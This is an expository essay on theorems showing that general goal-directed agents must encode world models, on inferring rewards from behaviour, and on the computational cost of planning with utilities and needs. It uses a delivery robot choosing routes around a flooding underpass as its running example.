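For a true probability p and N attempts, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

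A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, because each attempt takes two steps (returning to the crossing and seeing the result) and the first turn adds one more. For p = 0.3, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Attempts | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

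The results in the last column hold even though an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 need only succeed a tenth as often as the best one. With 1,000 presses, the chance of getting 200 greens or fewer is less than one in a billion, so a robot that bet on it would fall far short of that standard.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose the underpass floods on one trip in a thousand, and the observer asks the robot to bet on how many floods it will meet. A perfect robot bets on no floods until the number of trips reaches 693, so on shorter tests of this kind it makes the same bets as a robot that thinks floods are impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents, or agents with limited horizons, may not have to learn about some unlikely transitions. This matters when the stakes are high. If a flood had a utility of −40,000 because it would destroy the robot, a one-in-a-thousand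 chance would reduce the expected utility of the short route from 10 to about −30. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned the probability that should decide its choice.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents at each level of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. A simplified version of their algorithm then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most.

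At every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method worked anyway because their average failure rate was low. Longer goals eventually stopped helping much; for the most experienced agents, raising the maximum goal depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically wrong by about 0.03.

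These agents were programmed to learn an explicit model and plan with it, but the algorithm had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one in training, which is the more controversial part of the claim.

### Agents with only immediate goals

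Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose the robot can press a button or wave at a sensor, and both are equally likely to turn the light green at once. If its goal is a green light on the next step, pressing the button is a perfect choice whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so an observer can't infer the probability from that choice. If one action were better, the robot would have to know which, but not how likely either was to work.

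The need for a model therefore comes from having to handle many multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, and conclude that no agent can learn to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. However, Brooks's robots had fixed, built-in goals and took no instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It is consistent with his claim that such machines can do without a central model, but counts against extending that claim to machines that can carry out any of a wide range of instructions.

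Richens and colleagues think the theorem removes a major reason for avoiding explicit models, because an agent has to learn a model anyway. They add that explicit models make planning easier and reduce the experience an agent needs. But an engineer could instead conclude that there is less need to build in a model if any training that produces a sufficiently capable agent also produces one.

### Agents that randomise or can't see where they are

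Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and few can observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the guarantee requires a failure rate below 0.5. A robot that flips a coin to decide its first turn wins half the time whatever the value of k, because exactly one of the two alternatives will come true. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though its choices contain no information about the light. Below a failure rate of 0.5, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the odds are sufficiently uneven. The guarantee is looser than for agents that don't randomise. With p = 0.3, 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error is 0.081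 instead of 0.051.

Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states applies even to a robot that can't tell any two places apart, because the test goals have no time limit. If the robot wanders at random and presses the button whenever it happens to be at the crossing, it will eventually press it ten times. It needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it must judge which number of green lights is more likely, and it may succeed without ever finding out that it has.

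The result depends on the goals referring to the true state of the world, such as whether the light is really green. Cifuentes shows that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a robot to which everything looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. He also suggests that a penalty for taking a long time might make the theorem false.

A further result in the same paper makes the assumption about competence easier to accept. The button test uses complicated goals, because "at most 3 greens in 10" covers 176 different sequences. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as one green light on the next press or three failures in a row. With p = 0.3, three failures have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24, so a perfect robot prefers three failures to a single green, but prefers the green to four failures. These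 two choices alone show that the true probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### Average performance and memory

Richens and colleagues' assumption no longer holds if the agent fails completely even once, as happened in their own experiment. Nayebi instead assumes that the agent's regret, the share of the best possible success rate that it loses, is low on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi also allows the agent to choose at random.

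The proof relies on a formula for a single bet. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret is then

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

In the button test, a robot that always picks the worse side loses 97% of its possible success at k = 0, but only 46% at k = 3, where the odds are closer. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually be right about one-sided bets, though it can make mistakes on close ones. This is enough to locate its switching point roughly. Under the weaker assumption, however, the guaranteed bound on the error no longer shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. If the average regret is 0.05, the guarantee always allows an average error of at least 0.05.

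Nayebi also proves that a competent agent may need memory. Suppose the robot reaches the underpass and sees dry tarmac. The chance that water will arrive within ten minutes is 0.8 if the robot passed an overflowing drain on the way, and 0.2 if it didn't. The observer asks the robot to bet on whether water will come.

If the robot's memory is the same on both kinds of day, it has to bet on water with the same probability, q, on both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q on days when the drain overflows and with probability q on the others. If both kinds of day are equally common, it is wrong half the time on average, whatever q is. Each wrong bet lowers its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of three-quarters, so its average regret is 0.375. A robot with lower average regret must have kept some information about the drain in its memory.

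The same argument applies to regimes, which are lasting conditions such as a month in which the city's drains are blocked. If a bet is good in one regime and bad in another, but the robot currently sees the same thing in both, its memory has to distinguish them. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, since both can influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that such an agent would feel anything. The proof doesn't fully support this comparison, because a robot that kept a complete log of everything it had seen would satisfy the theorem without having a separate variable for the state of the drains. The regimes in the proof also differ in which bet is more likely to win, whereas a mood or a drive such as hunger can change how much winning is worth.

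Both theorems leave some causal questions open. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Taking on new goals in an unchanged environment requires less causal knowledge. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action does may not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a crossing has two buttons, and each works half the time. A hidden coin flip might determine whether both buttons work or neither does, or it might determine which one works. If the robot presses the left button and gets a green light, the right button would also have worked in the first case but not in the second. The robot can choose well without knowing which case it is in, because pressing either button has the same expected utility in both.

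### Fair bets and varying odds

Suppose a robot starts the day behind a closed shutter. The day will be either dry throughout or wet throughout, and the chance of a dry day is 0.6 in one city and 0.9 in another. A perfect robot asked to bet on the weather would bet on dry in both cities. Nayebi proves that, in an environment with this structure, the best answer to every fair bet about what the robot will see is the same in both cities. An observer who offers only fair bets can therefore learn which outcome is more likely, but not how much more likely.

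The button test avoided this problem because the robot could press the same button ten times, and changing k changed the odds. Today's weather happens only once, so the observer has to vary the odds another way. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Ten lotteries might have chances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If the chance of a dry day is 0.6, a perfect robot turns down the six lotteries with chances up to 0.55, and if it is 0.9, the robot turns down nine. The share of lotteries it turns down is the estimate, which is within 0.05 of the truth for a perfect agent. With a single lottery at 0.5, equivalent to a fair bet, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

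Von Neumann's construction also varies a known probability, but does so to find utilities. Here the observer keeps the prize the same and varies the probability to find the robot's confidence in an event.

The result also suggests that what a robot must learn about values depends on the choices it faces, although this is an inference and not part of Nayebi's proof. A robot that chooses only between outcomes that are certain needs to know only their order. Even a robot that faces gambles may not need much more if the odds never change. When the chance of a flood is always 0.1, the safe route is best whether a flood has a utility of −40 or −400, so a robot trained under those conditions need not learn the difference. If the chance varies from day to day, a successful robot has to switch routes when it passes 0.04. That threshold reflects the size of the loss from a flood relative to the gain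 from arriving early, though the robot could still follow it as a rule without representing either quantity.

### Where the goal comes from

In all of these theorems, the agent receives its goal from someone else. Zhu likewise frames the general problem as one in which the agent is given a task and has to work out the relevant facts about its environment. A robot that meets the theorems' conditions has information that would help it deliver parcels or flood a basement, but it need not prefer one to the other until it receives an instruction. The theorems therefore don't show that it has a utility model.

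The theorems also don't show that the agent represents stakes. Every goal is either achieved or not, so an observer can give success a utility of 1 and failure 0. The expected utility of a bet is then its probability of winning. In the button test, the expected-utility gap between the two turns is 0.94 at k = 0 and 0.23 at k = 2, but the stakes are always 1. A robot can pass all the tests without distinguishing a failure that delays it by a few minutes from one that destroys it.

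The theorems also don't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes one. For example, an engineer who knew that the light turns green 30% of the time could write out a table with the correct first turn for every k. A robot that looked up its moves in this table would pass the test, and an observer could recover the 30% from its choices, but the robot would never predict anything. Researchers have found planners inside some trained networks, but they did so by examining the networks themselves.

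The recovered model might differ from what the agent believes, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the algorithm estimates the real probabilities. To recover the agent's beliefs, an observer can assume instead that the agent would do well if its own model were correct. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm then returns that model. These assumptions are much weaker than Savage's, since the agent doesn't need a complete ranking of all possible acts. But the observer has to assume that the agent has a world model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

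### Working out the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues group it with planning and their own method. Each of the three uses two pieces of information to find a third.

| Method | Starts from | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal or reward |
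| Richens and colleagues' algorithm | Policy and goal | World model |

However, many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that the underpass floods with probability 0.1 and sees the robot take the safe route. To fix the scale, the observer assigns a utility of 8 to safe delivery and 10 to early delivery. The observer can then infer only that a flood has a utility below −10. It could be −11 or −40,000, so the stakes could be 19 or 40,008. Watching the robot make the same choice every day for a year wouldn't narrow the range.

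An observer could learn the robot's reward by seeing it act in different conditions. Richens and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward only by knowing its optimal policy in several environments. For example, the observer might watch the robot on four days with different chances of a flood.

| Chance of a flood | Robot's choice | Implied utility of a flood |
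|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Safe route | Below −10 |
| 0.05 | Safe route | Below −30 |
| 0.03 | Short route | Above −57 |
| 0.02 | Short route | Above −90 |

Together, these choices imply that the utility of a flood is between −57 and −30 and that the stakes are between 38 and 65. More days with chances close to 0.04 would narrow both ranges.

These figures depend on the robot knowing the true chance of a flood. A robot that believed floods were half as likely as they are, and valued a flood at −90 instead of −40, would make the same four choices. So, as Levine points out, many combinations of a goal and a world model still fit the same behaviour.

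Inverse reinforcement learning requires a world model, and the method of Richens and colleagues requires a goal. An observer who has only watched a robot act has neither. If the robot takes instructions, the observer might be able to combine the two methods, first giving it a series of test goals to find out what it believes about floods, then watching which route it takes without instructions. The resulting utilities would be better founded than those inferred from behaviour alone, but they would still be fitted.

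## What it costs to plan with values and needs

An agent that has a world model and utilities still has to combine them before it can choose. For the delivery robot at its fork, this takes a few multiplications, because each route leads straight to its outcomes. But most choices lead to further choices, and the amount of calculation then grows very quickly as the agent looks further ahead.

### Backing values up a tree

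Suppose the robot has two deliveries to make from its depot, and a flood causes a loss of 40 and puts it out of action for the rest of the day. It can choose its first route by working backward from the last delivery. With one delivery left, the safe route is worth 8 and the short route 5, so being at the depot at that point is worth 8. Taking the safe route first is then worth 8 + 8 = 16. Taking the short route first is worth 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 12.2, because the robot makes its second delivery only if the underpass is dry.

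Looking one delivery further ahead widens the expected-utility gap from 3 to 3.8. With ten deliveries to make, the gap is 10.2 and the stakes are 120 instead of 48. If the robot looked only one step ahead, its designer would have to add the lost deliveries to the −40 by hand, but the calculation includes them when it plans further ahead.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, use the general form of this calculation, which is a recursion:

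V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{h−1}(s′) ], with V₀(s) = 0.

V_h(s) is the value of situation s when the agent looks h steps ahead. R(s, a) is the expected immediate utility of taking action a in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less when it is below 1. It was 1 in the robot's two deliveries.

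Applying the recursion from the agent's present situation produces a planning tree. If the agent always has 10 actions and each can turn out in 3 ways, every situation has 30 branches. The tree then has 30 end points, or leaves, at depth 1 and 810,000 at depth 4. A computer that scored a million leaves a second would finish a depth-4 tree in less than a second, but would need more than a week for a depth-8 tree.

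### Storing values instead of computing them

An agent can choose with much less computation by remembering how well each action has turned out. Psychologists and neuroscientists call choice by look-ahead "model-based" and choice by stored, or cached, values "model-free". *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes model-free choice as replacing computation with memory. A model-free agent with 10 actions looks up 10 numbers and takes the action with the highest number.

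The agent learns these numbers from prediction errors. After each step, it adds the utility it just received to the stored value of its new location, then subtracts the stored value of the location it left. The result is the error. Suppose the robot leaves the depot, which has a stored value of 8, receives no utility on the way, and reaches a crossing with a stored value of 6. Ignoring discounting, the error is 0 + 6 − 8 = −2. If the robot corrects a tenth of each error, it lowers the depot's value to 7.8.

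So the robot can learn before the trip is over, but each correction moves information back by only one step. If something changes at the end of a ten-step route, the robot may have to travel the route ten times before the change affects the value at the start. Dolan and Dayan therefore call the method computationally efficient but statistically inefficient.

The two methods can also be combined. The recursion gives every leaf a value of 0, as if nothing happened afterwards, but Kearns and colleagues note that an agent with a rough estimate of each situation's value can use that estimate at the leaves instead. A depth-2 tree then reflects what might happen after the second step.

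| Method | Values scored or looked up for one choice |
|---|---|
| Tree to depth 4 | 810,000 |
| Tree to depth 2 with cached values at the leaves | 900 |
| Cached values alone | 10 |

Discounting reduces the effect of errors in the cached values. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 at the leaves of a depth-2 tree can change the values at the root by at most 8.1.

### Trees against tables

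Planning in a small world can take much less computation than the figure of 810,000 suggests. If the robot's city has only 1,000 possible situations, the leaves of a depth-4 tree repeat each of them 810 times on average. The robot could instead work out V₁ for all 1,000 situations, use the results to work out V₂, and continue to V₄. This method, called dynamic programming, scores 1,000 × 10 × 3 = 30,000 outcomes per round and 120,000 in all, less than a sixth of the tree's total. It also gives the best action in every situation, not just the present one.

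A search tree is worth building when there are too many situations to list, because its size depends on the number of branches and the depth, not on the size of the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason tree search succeeds in very large worlds when it looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The number of situations therefore determines whether tree search takes less computation than listing them all, and an agent with needs has to distinguish many more situations.

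### Utilities that depend on needs

So far the robot's utilities have been fixed. For an animal, food is worth more when it is hungry, and a robot's designers might likewise want a charging point to count for more when the battery is low. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, give a simple formula for this. They define the need m as the desired level of some resource minus its present level. An action that adds an amount r of the resource then has a utility of roughly

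U = m × r.

They derive the formula m × r by assuming that a state gets worse with the square of its distance from the ideal, so being short by 4 is four times as bad as being short by 2. Under that assumption, the exact utility is m × r − r²/2, and m × r is close to it only when r is small compared with the need, m. Suppose the robot's charge runs from 0 to 10 and its ideal level is 6.

| Charge now | Charge gained | Need | Need × amount | Exact utility |
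|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The same 2 units of charge are good for the robot when its charge is at 2 and bad when it is at 8. Van Swieten and Bogacz compare this with salt, which animals seek when they are short of it and avoid when they are not. In the second row, the robot ends up as far above its ideal charge as it started below it, so it gains nothing, though the simple formula gives 32.

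When an agent has several needs, one need can change the value of satisfying another. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) treats the agent's internal condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each need, and defines reward as the reduction in its distance from the ideal point. If this is straight-line distance, for example, and the robot is 3 units short of charge with no other need, a full recharge reduces the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If the robot is also 4 units short of safety because it is standing in traffic, the distance is 5 before the recharge and 4 after it, so the same recharge has a reward of only 1.

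Defining reward as a reduction in distance from the ideal can also leave an agent with no reason to stay there. A robot that lets its charge fall 5 below the ideal and then restores it receives −5 followed by +5, the same total as if it had stayed at the ideal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that such rewards keep an agent close to its ideal condition only if it discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fall and recovery total −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the robot has a reason to avoid them.

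### What a change of need costs

The robot's map of the city stays correct when its battery runs down, so a planner that scores outcomes by current needs can keep the branches of its tree. But each time the robot's needs change, the planner has to rescore the leaves and pass the new values back up to the root. For the depth-4 tree, that means another 810,000 scores each time.

An agent that caches only totals is worse off, because a value it learned with a full battery may be badly wrong with an empty one. Van Swieten and Bogacz propose a way round this in their model of learning in the brain. Their agent stores the average *amount* of a resource that an action has brought, and multiplies it by the present need when it chooses. This still takes only one lookup and one multiplication for each action and need. But the agent relies on the simple formula, so it would overvalue the large recharge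 in the table, and it considers only current needs.

Sometimes an agent should plan with the needs it will have later instead of its current ones. A robot that sets out with a full battery for a distant customer will need charge by the time it arrives. To foresee this, it has to predict its own condition along with the city's, and treat "at the crossing with a full battery" and "at the crossing with an empty battery" as different situations. If the robot has 4 needs at 5 levels each, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so a world of 1,000 situations becomes one of 625,000.

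This reverses the earlier comparison between tables and trees. Four rounds of dynamic programming now score 75 million outcomes, while a depth-4 tree still has 810,000 leaves if the robot's needs change predictably along each path. The caching agent now has to store 6.25 million action values instead of 10,000, and it has to learn each one from experience unless it can generalise across combinations of needs.

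The world model doesn't have to grow nearly as much. How far a recharge fills the battery depends on the current charge and the size of the recharge, not on the weather or the robot's safety. With 5 levels of each, this takes a table of 25 entries, and four such tables cover all the needs. The values are harder to split up this way, because the best action at the crossing may depend on charge and safety together.

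### A planner that foresees hunger

Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011), in *The value of foresight*, built a planner of this kind to model how people and perhaps some animals act on needs they don't yet feel, as when someone shops for food after a large lunch. Their agent has two needs, hunger and thirst, each at a level from 0 to 4. Food and water come in amounts from 0 to 4. The utility of a meal is the lower of the hunger level and the amount of food, divided by 4, so a large meal is worth little to an agent that is barely hungry.

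The new part is a set of rules, called a motivational forward model, that the agent uses to predict its own needs. Eating reduces hunger by the amount of food, to a minimum of zero. Hunger that has reached zero rises to 2 at the next step. Thirst follows the same rules. The agent adds up the utilities along each path, using the needs it expects at each point, and finds the path with the highest total.

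They compared it with a baseline planner that can also look ahead but gives utility only to what satisfies whichever need is strongest at the start. Both agents faced a T-shaped maze in which turning left or right led to two places in a row. In the first simulation, the agent had hunger of 4 and thirst of 2. Both places on the left had food of 3. The first place on the right had water of 2, and the second had food of 3.

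If the agent goes left, it eats 3 and gets a utility of 3/4. Its hunger is now 1, so the second meal adds only 1/4, for a total of 1. If it goes right, it drinks 2 for a utility of 2/4, then eats 3 while still at full hunger for another 3/4, for a total of 1.25. The agent with foresight went right. The baseline planner went left because it valued the second meal there as if it would still be at full hunger.

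In the second simulation, both paths began with the same meal, which would leave the agent nearly full but soon thirsty. More food followed on the left and water on the right. In the third, which was about storing food, the agent was not hungry and only slightly thirsty, with food on the left and a little water on the right.

| Simulation | Total on the left | Total on the right | With foresight | Baseline |
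|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing the stronger need | 1 | 1.25 | Right | Left |
| Foreseeing thirst after a meal | 1 | 1.25 | Right | Left |
| Storing food for later hunger | 0.5 | 0.25 | Left | Right |

The baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores thirst whenever hunger is stronger. But the result doesn't depend on this weakness, since a planner that considered both needs but wrongly assumed they would stay the same would also have gone left in the first two mazes and right in the third. The third simulation shows less than its description suggests, because the agent doesn't choose whether to store food; the rules make it do so whenever it isn't hungry but expects to be.

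Pezzulo and Rigoli also let the agent assign utility to its own anticipation. In a fourth maze, it must receive the same electric shock, worth −5, after either 5 or 20 seconds. An agent that counted only the shock and didn't discount for delay would have no preference. They add a penalty for dread of 1.25 for the early shock and 4 for the late one, and the agent takes the early shock. This choice is consistent with maximising utility if the waiting counts as an outcome, though it can otherwise look like a failure to do so.

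These simulations show that foreseeing needs can improve choices, but the mazes are too small to test whether an agent would have enough computing resources to do it. Five places, five levels of hunger and five of thirst give only 125 combinations, and the agent makes a single choice. Pezzulo and Rigoli accept that limited computing resources could make real planning suboptimal, and suggest approximate methods as a remedy. They also grant that an agent can learn future-oriented actions by caching, although slowly and only where conditions are stable. Experiments are needed to determine whether animals foresee their needs or use a simpler method.

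### When a flood does less damage

Suppose the company fits the robot with a waterproof casing, so that it loses 5 instead of 40 in a flood and is no longer put out of action. With the chance of a flood still at 0.1, the short route is now worth 8.5 and the safe route 8. The stakes have fallen from 48 to 13, and the best choice has changed from the safe route to the short one.

A robot that plans needs only one new number. Once somebody replaces −40 with −5, it calculates 8.5 for the short route and takes that route on its next trip. If nobody updates the utility to account for the casing, the robot will keep planning correctly with the wrong utility.

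The caching robot has stored only one value for each route, 8 for the safe one and 5 for the short one, so there is no separate −40 for a flood that anybody could replace. It takes the safe route and receives 8 as predicted, so it has nothing to correct. Because it never enters the underpass, it never learns that floods now do little damage. It can lose 0.5 on every trip indefinitely without any sign that something is wrong.

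Trying the short route occasionally would solve this, but slowly. If the robot corrects a tenth of each prediction error, the stored 5 climbs towards 8.5 and on average passes 8 after 19 tries. A robot that tries the short route on one trip in twenty would need about 380 trips. Nine dry trips in a row would also be enough, but a single flood soon afterwards would take the stored value from just above 8 to below 7, and the robot would return to the safe route. Exploring also had a drawback before the casing was fitted, when each trip through the underpass was worth on average 3 less than the safe route.

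A change for the worse is easier to notice. If the casing later fails without anybody realising, while the robot is using the short route with a stored value of 8.5, the first flood brings a reward of −40. The robot corrects the stored value by a tenth of the error, which lowers it to 3.65, and switches to the safe route. It learns quickly, but only after suffering a loss that a planner told about the failure would have avoided by switching beforehand. A caching agent learns only about the actions it takes, so it does not find out when an action it avoids has become better.

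Dolan and Dayan describe how researchers use this difference as a test. The researchers change what an outcome is worth and watch whether an animal changes its behaviour before experiencing the result. An immediate switch rules out an agent that caches only totals, but it doesn't prove that the agent searched a tree, because some designs that need less computation also switch at once.

### Looking less far ahead

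The simplest way to reduce the computation a tree requires is to limit how many steps ahead it looks. How much value this loses depends on what can happen after the last step considered. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make, and its casing protects its parts but a flood still ends its working day. If it looks only one delivery ahead, it compares an expected value of 8.5 for the short route with 8 for the safe route, and takes the short route every time. It earns about 55 over the day on average, because it will probably be stranded before the end. If it looks ahead to the end of the day, it earns 80.5 on average by taking the safe route nine times and the short route only for the last delivery, when a flood can't prevent any later ones.

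Discounting future utility gives an agent a principled place to stop planning ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, anything 44 steps away counts for less than 1% of its utility. At 0.99, that threshold is 459 steps away, and even a tree with two branches per step would be impossible to build that deep. A fixed limit also uses as much computation on a trivial choice as on an important one, so some agents use rules to decide when further planning is no longer worthwhile.

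### Sampling the future

An action may also have far more than three outcomes. If the robot's position after each move could be any of a million points, a tree that listed every outcome would be too large to compute even at depth 2. Kearns and colleagues sample outcomes instead. For each action, their planner uses a simulator of the world to draw a fixed number of random outcomes, C, then does the same from each of those, down to depth H. With k actions, the running time is proportional to (kC)^H, however many situations the world contains. They prove that the resulting choices are close to the best, even though the tree may cover only a tiny fraction of what could happen.

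The guarantee requires a very large number of samples. For 10 actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formulas from Kearns and colleagues require a depth of 79 and about 59 billion samples per action at every point in the tree. These are worst-case figures, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. One is to take fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less, which reduces the running time to its square root. Even so, *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) calculates that the method would need at least 8 billion calls to the simulator on a test problem with five actions.

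Random samples can also miss the outcome that matters most. In the earlier case, a one-in-a-thousand flood with a utility of −40,000 makes the short route worth about −30. If the robot draws 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none contains a flood, in which case it will value the short route at 10. The number of samples that Kearns and colleagues require rises with the square of the largest possible value, so if outcomes become a thousand times larger, a planner needs at least a million times as many samples to keep the same accuracy.

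They also prove that no planner can avoid exponential growth if all it knows about the world comes from a simulator. Their example is a tree in which every situation offers two actions and a single prize lies at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way shows where the prize is, so the planner has to search the leaves, and at a depth of 20 there are about a million of them.

No two paths meet in that example. Where paths overlap, a planner can do better by sharing samples between them. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) draw one common set of possible next situations for each step and use it to evaluate every action. If an action is twice as likely to lead to a situation as the sampling method was to draw it, that situation gets twice the weight in evaluating the action. With 10 actions and 100 situations per step, each further step adds 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000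 evaluations, so looking 40 steps ahead takes about 3.9 million. A tree with 30 branches per situation passes that number at depth 5, where it has 24.3 million leaves.

The planner has to know, at least approximately, how likely each action is to lead to each sampled situation, which a simulator alone doesn't provide. The shared set must also suit all the actions. If turning left and turning right lead to entirely different districts, each turn can use only part of the set. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with depth when the overlap is good enough and some other conditions hold. In three simulated control tasks, their planner matched or beat tree-based planners, often in less time.

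### Storing where actions lead

A caching agent fails after a change of utility because its stored totals mix where an action leads with what the outcomes are worth. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way to keep them apart, the successor representation. For each situation s, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other situation s′ from then on, with later visits discounted. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) is the utility of being in s′, then

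V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′).

The robot's stored visits for the short route are 0.9 to an early delivery and 0.1 to a flood. With an early delivery worth 10 and a flood worth −40, the sum is 9 − 4 = 5. When the casing reduces the flood damage to −5, the sum becomes 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, and the robot switches routes at once without building a tree. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) points out that an agent can learn these numbers the way it learns cached values, by correcting prediction errors. The errors are in predicted visits instead of utility, so the agent needs no separate world model to plan with.

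For a world of 1,000 situations, the representation stores a million numbers, while a table of cached values stores a thousand. The agent can adjust easily when its current needs change, because it only has to rescore the 1,000 situations, multiply the scores by the stored numbers and add up the results. To foresee its future needs, it would have to track 625,000 combinations of situation and need, which would require about 390 billion stored numbers.

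The stored visits also depend on how the agent used to behave. *Reward Bases* (2024) defines them by the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the agent's current policy. Suppose there is a second customer beyond the underpass, but the robot has always turned home after serving the first, so its expected visits to the second are zero. If a delivery there becomes worth 20, it adds 0 × 20 to the sum, and the short route looks no better than before. A planner would try the extra step in its tree and include the 20 in the route's value.

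Changes in the world cause a similar problem. If repaired drains reduce the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.02, the robot with the successor representation still stores the old figure, and may have to correct the numbers for every situation from which it might reach the underpass.

The expected visit counts keep some information about the stakes that a cached total of 5 loses, since they show that a flood is possible and the robot has a separate utility for it. But because the counts are averages, an expected 0.1 visits to a flood could mean a 10% chance of one flood in a day or a 5% chance of two, and the robot's maximum loss differs between the two. An agent that needs to distinguish these cases has to represent the possible futures separately, as the branches of a planning tree do.

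## How stakes set the amount of thinking worth doing

To decide when to stop planning, an agent has to compare what it might gain from more thinking with the resources that thinking would use. It therefore needs to know how large that gain might be, not just how its options rank by expected utility.

### What a flood check is worth

Suppose the delivery robot can look through a camera in the underpass before it sets out. If the underpass is dry, it takes the short route for a utility of 10, and if it has flooded, it takes the safe route for 8. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, compared with 8 if it doesn't look. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if waiting for the camera lowers utility by less than 1.8. If waiting lowers it by 5, the robot should take the safe route without looking.

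Now suppose the robot carries more valuable parcels, so every utility in the original table is 100 times larger, but using the camera still reduces utility by 5. Without looking, the safe route is still the best choice, with an expected utility of 800 against 500. Looking first raises the expected utility to 980, a gain of 180 before subtracting the 5 for using the camera, so the robot should now look.

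Economists call this gain the value of information. The same reasoning applies to thinking, which brings in no new facts but lets an agent work out what follows from the facts it has. The robot might already have the rainfall figures and a map of the drains, and need ten seconds to calculate whether the underpass has flooded. I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way in 1968, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2012). The computer scientists Stuart Russell (not the Russell of the stakes ratio) and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation c to an agent with beliefs b:

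VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision from performing c and continuing optimally − cost of the computations.

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best.

*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two reasons not to compute: the gain doesn't justify the time, or the result can't make a difference. If the camera is blurred and right only 70% of the time, whether the underpass is wet or dry, a dry-looking picture lowers the chance of a flood from 0.1 to about 0.045. The short route is worth taking only below 0.04, so the robot will take the safe route whatever it sees. A single look therefore can't improve its choice, even if all the utilities are multiplied by 100.

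Higher stakes can also leave the value of a good check unchanged. The table shows the value of a perfect check at different chances of a flood, first with the usual flood utility of −40 and then with −400.

| Chance of a flood | Best unchecked choice (flood at −40) | Value of a check, flood at −40 (stakes 48) | Value of a check, flood at −400 (stakes 408) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Short route | 0.05 | 0.41 |
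| 0.04 | Either | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | Safe route | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | Safe route | 1.00 | 1.00 |

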